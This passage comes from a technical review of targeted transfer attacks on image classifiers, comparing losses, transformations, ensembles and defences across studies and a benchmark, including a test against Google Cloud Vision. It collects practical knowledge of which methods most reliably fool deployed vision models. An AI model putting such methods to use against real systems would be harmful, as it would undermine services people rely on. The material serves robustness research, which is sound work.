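| Inception-v3 | 100 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| Inception-v3 | 300 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 9.4 |

On DenseNet-121, the logit loss beats cross-entropy by 2.4 points after 20 steps and by 30 points after 300. Earlier studies missed most of this difference because they usually ran 20 steps or fewer, as was normal for untargeted attacks. After 300 steps, the average success rate over all twelve pairings of the four networks is about 23% for the logit loss and 10% for cross-entropy.

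Zhao, Liu and Larson also tested momentum, TI and DI separately. DI alone produced substantial targeted transfer, while momentum or TI alone barely improved on the plain attack's poor result. All three together did best. In the 2017 untargeted experiments, by contrast, momentum alone doubled I-FGSM's success. Zhao, Liu and Larson argue that momentum steadies the direction of the steps but cannot aim it more accurately at the target, whereas DI's fresh random resizing at each step makes the gradient less specific to the surrogate.

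The choice of target matters nearly as much as the loss. Here the target is the class at a given rank in the predictions for the original image:

| Loss | 2nd | 10th | 200th | 500th | 1000th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.9 | 76.7 | 49.7 | 43.1 | 25.1 |
| Logit | 83.8 | 81.3 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 52.8 |

An attack on the second-ranked class is close to an untargeted attack, and cross-entropy works best for it. Testing on such easy targets would therefore lead researchers to choose the wrong loss for harder ones.

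Ensembles can also hide the difference between the two losses. When the surrogates included close relatives of the held-out victim, cross-entropy reached 87.7% after 100 steps and the logit loss reached 88.1%. When no surrogate shared the victim's architecture, the logit loss was again far ahead.

### Simple attacks against trained generators

The strongest of the elaborate methods was TTP, which trains a separate image generator for each target class on a large set of extra images. Zhao, Liu and Larson compared TTP with the logit attack on ten target classes.

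| Budget and surrogates | DenseNet-121, TTP | DenseNet-121, logit | VGG-16, TTP | VGG-16, logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255, ResNet-50 | 79.6 | 75.9 | 78.6 | 72.5 |
| 16/255, four ResNets | 92.9 | 99.4 | 89.6 | 97.7 |
| 8/255, ResNet-50 | 37.5 | 44.5 | 46.7 | 46.8 |
| 8/255, four ResNets | 63.2 | 92.6 | 66.2 | 87.0 |

The simple attack therefore rivals TTP but does not beat it everywhere. With one surrogate at the usual budget, TTP leads by 4 to 6 points, and its lead is larger on a harder victim. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2024), TTP reached 39.8% on Inception-v3 with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, against 24.4% for the best of four improved iterative attacks. At half the budget, both figures fell below 6%.

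The other elaborate method, FDA, trains small classifiers on the surrogate's internal features. Its code was not public, so Zhao, Liu and Larson could compare it only on images with no limit on the perturbation. Even cross-entropy beat FDA on those images, but this is weak evidence about attacks with a limited perturbation.

They also submitted 100 adversarial images, made on four different networks with 300 steps, to Google Cloud Vision. It returned the target, or a label close to it in meaning, for 18 images with the logit loss and 7 with cross-entropy. The true label disappeared for 51 images with either loss, so the choice of loss made no difference to untargeted success.

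### What still helps with the right loss and enough steps

Zeng and colleagues started from the same combination of momentum, TI and DI, with 200 steps and a budget of 16/255. With cross-entropy loss and ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Inception-v3 predicted the chosen label on 3.9% of images and DenseNet-121 on 44.9%. An average over victims therefore depends heavily on which victims it includes. Inception-v3 was hard to attack from every surrogate in both studies. Zhao, Liu and Larson suggest that the reason is its unusual design, which places convolutions of several sizes side by side, but they did not test this.

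The table shows what several changes do to these rates.

| Attack | Surrogate | Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | ResNet-50 | 3.9 | 44.9 | 30.5 |
| Logit | ResNet-50 | 9.1 | 70.0 | 61.9 |
| Margin | ResNet-50 | 11.0 | 71.0 | 61.0 |
| SH | ResNet-50 | 9.6 | 74.3 | 63.5 |
| SU | ResNet-50 | 11.1 | 72.5 | 64.7 |
| Cross-entropy, fine-tuned | ResNet-50 | 13.6 | 66.3 | 60.2 |
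| Logit, fine-tuned | ResNet-50 | 18.7 | 78.6 | 69.3 |
| Cross-entropy | mildly robust ResNet-50 | 14.4 | 59.0 | 24.8 |
| Logit | mildly robust ResNet-50 | 26.1 | 78.6 | 55.9 |

Margin, SH and SU are later alternatives to the logit attack. Margin scales the logits down before applying cross-entropy, which keeps the target's probability away from 1. SH suppresses every non-target class in which the surrogate is confident. SU, the attack by Wei and colleagues, adds the same perturbation to the whole image and to a random enlarged crop of it, then rewards similar internal features in the two. Both must go through the surrogate at every step. Averaged over the three victims, these attacks improve on the logit attack by 0.7 to 2.4 points, while the logit loss improves on cross-entropy by 21 points.

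Fine-tuning here changes the image, not the network. After 160 ordinary steps, a short second phase strengthens the internal features that support the target class and weakens those that support the original class, and the attack averages the images produced along the way. This raises the success rate of the cross-entropy attack by about 20 points but that of the logit attack by only 8.5, which suggests that much of the apparent gain depends on a weak baseline. On Inception-v3, however, fine-tuning doubles the logit attack's success rate.

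The last two rows use a surrogate adversarially trained against very small changes, a mild kind of training that the tests on robust victims did not include. This surrogate nearly triples the logit attack's success on Inception-v3 but lowers it by 6 points on VGG-16. It requires no extra gradients during the attack.

A possible reason is that targeted transfer relies on features that look like the target class. Zhao, Liu and Larson saw recognisable traces of the target in perturbations made without a size limit. They contrast this with untargeted attacks, which can succeed by disturbing non-robust features alone. Wei and colleagues found related evidence when they added each perturbation to other images. Perturbations made with momentum, TI and DI caused more of those images to be classified as the target than I-FGSM's did, so they carried more of the target class and depended less on the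 image they were added to.

### Transformations and ensembles in the 2026 benchmark

For targeted attacks, Wang and colleagues used the same thirteen models and budget of 16/255 but ran 300 steps. They list no results for I-FGSM or MI-FGSM from ResNet-50 alone, so these results cannot show the full gain over the plain attack. The averages below exclude the surrogate.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | Three convolutional networks | Four transformers | HGD | Best result on the other four defences |
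|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SU | 100.0 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 0.0 |
| Logit | 57.2 | 19.6 | 10.8 | 32.6 | 0.1 |
| ODI | 98.8 | 24.7 | 19.8 | 31.6 | 0.3 |
| BSR | 100.0 | 22.7 | 30.1 | 17.7 | 0.1 |
| CFM | 99.1 | 54.7 | 42.4 | 54.2 | 0.8 |
| Everywhere | 99.8 | 60.5 | 49.1 | 56.3 | 2.1 |
| L2T | 100.0 | 82.8 | 73.7 | 86.8 | 2.9 |
| OPS | 84.4 | 24.3 | 23.2 | 70.0 | 48.8 |

The logit attack's success rate on its own surrogate is suspiciously low. An attack with full access and 300 steps should rarely fail there, and most of the other attacks rarely do. Something in the set-up probably weakened it, so its row is a poor baseline.

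Among the transformations, BSR shuffles and rotates blocks of the image, ODI renders the image on a random three-dimensional object, and Everywhere builds the surrogate's input from many small regions so that the target appears all over it. L2T learns which combination of transformations to apply at each step. L2T, an untargeted method, beats Everywhere by more than 20 points on both groups of networks, although Wang and colleagues call Everywhere the state of the art and conclude that transformations designed for targeted attacks generally do better. CFM, which mixes in features from other images inside the surrogate, comes close to Everywhere.

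Elaborate combinations may not be necessary. *S4ST* (2024) relies on a simple scaling transformation and reports an average targeted success rate of 77.7% over ten target classes, 17.2 points above a rival transformation that takes about four times as long. It also reports beating SASD-WS, which retrains the surrogate on 1.2 million images, by 6.2 points.

Adding surrogates does not replace such transformations. The plain ensemble's published average is 26.2%, but almost all of that comes from its own four surrogates. On the four transformers it averages 0.6%, while MBA averages 40.7% and SASD-WS 38.0%. In the untargeted test, the plain ensemble averages 54.4% on the same transformers. It adds only momentum, whereas the successful ensembles in Zhao, Liu and Larson's tests also used DI. This is probably the main reason for the contrast, although the victims also differ. Two ensemble refinements,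 SVRE and AdaEA, often fail even on their own surrogates, so their low scores reflect a failed search more than poor transfer.

### Defences and the odd OPS row

In the benchmark's targeted tests, every attack except OPS gets the chosen label on at most 0.3% of images from the adversarially trained network and 0.4% from random smoothing. The highest success rate against the diffusion-based cleaner is 2.9%. Against NRP it is 3.5%, except for SVRE, which reaches 18.1%. HGD is the only defence that regularly fails, and attacks that do well on undefended networks usually do well against it too.

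These figures are easier to interpret than the untargeted ones, because a victim that misclassifies an unaltered image will hardly ever predict the target class. The targeted rates therefore have no baseline like the 40% that every untargeted attack reaches against the adversarially trained network. But all the surrogates had ordinary training, so the near-zero rates do not show what a robust surrogate could achieve.

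OPS, the attack by Guo and colleagues that had the highest untargeted success rates, scores 45.2% against the adversarially trained network, 36.3% against random smoothing, 48.8% against NRP and 39.1% against DiffPure. These scores most likely count all errors, not only the target label. OPS gets the chosen label from the undefended ViT only 13% of the time, so a 45% targeted rate on an adversarially trained network would be surprising, whereas most attacks have untargeted rates of about 40% to 50% on that network. The benchmark's printed formula for success also counts any wrong answer. Wang and colleagues do not comment on the discrepancy.

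If that is right, the published OPS average of 37.7% is far too high. On the seven undefended victim models, OPS averages 23.7%, slightly below BSR's 27.0% and less than a third of L2T's 77.6%.
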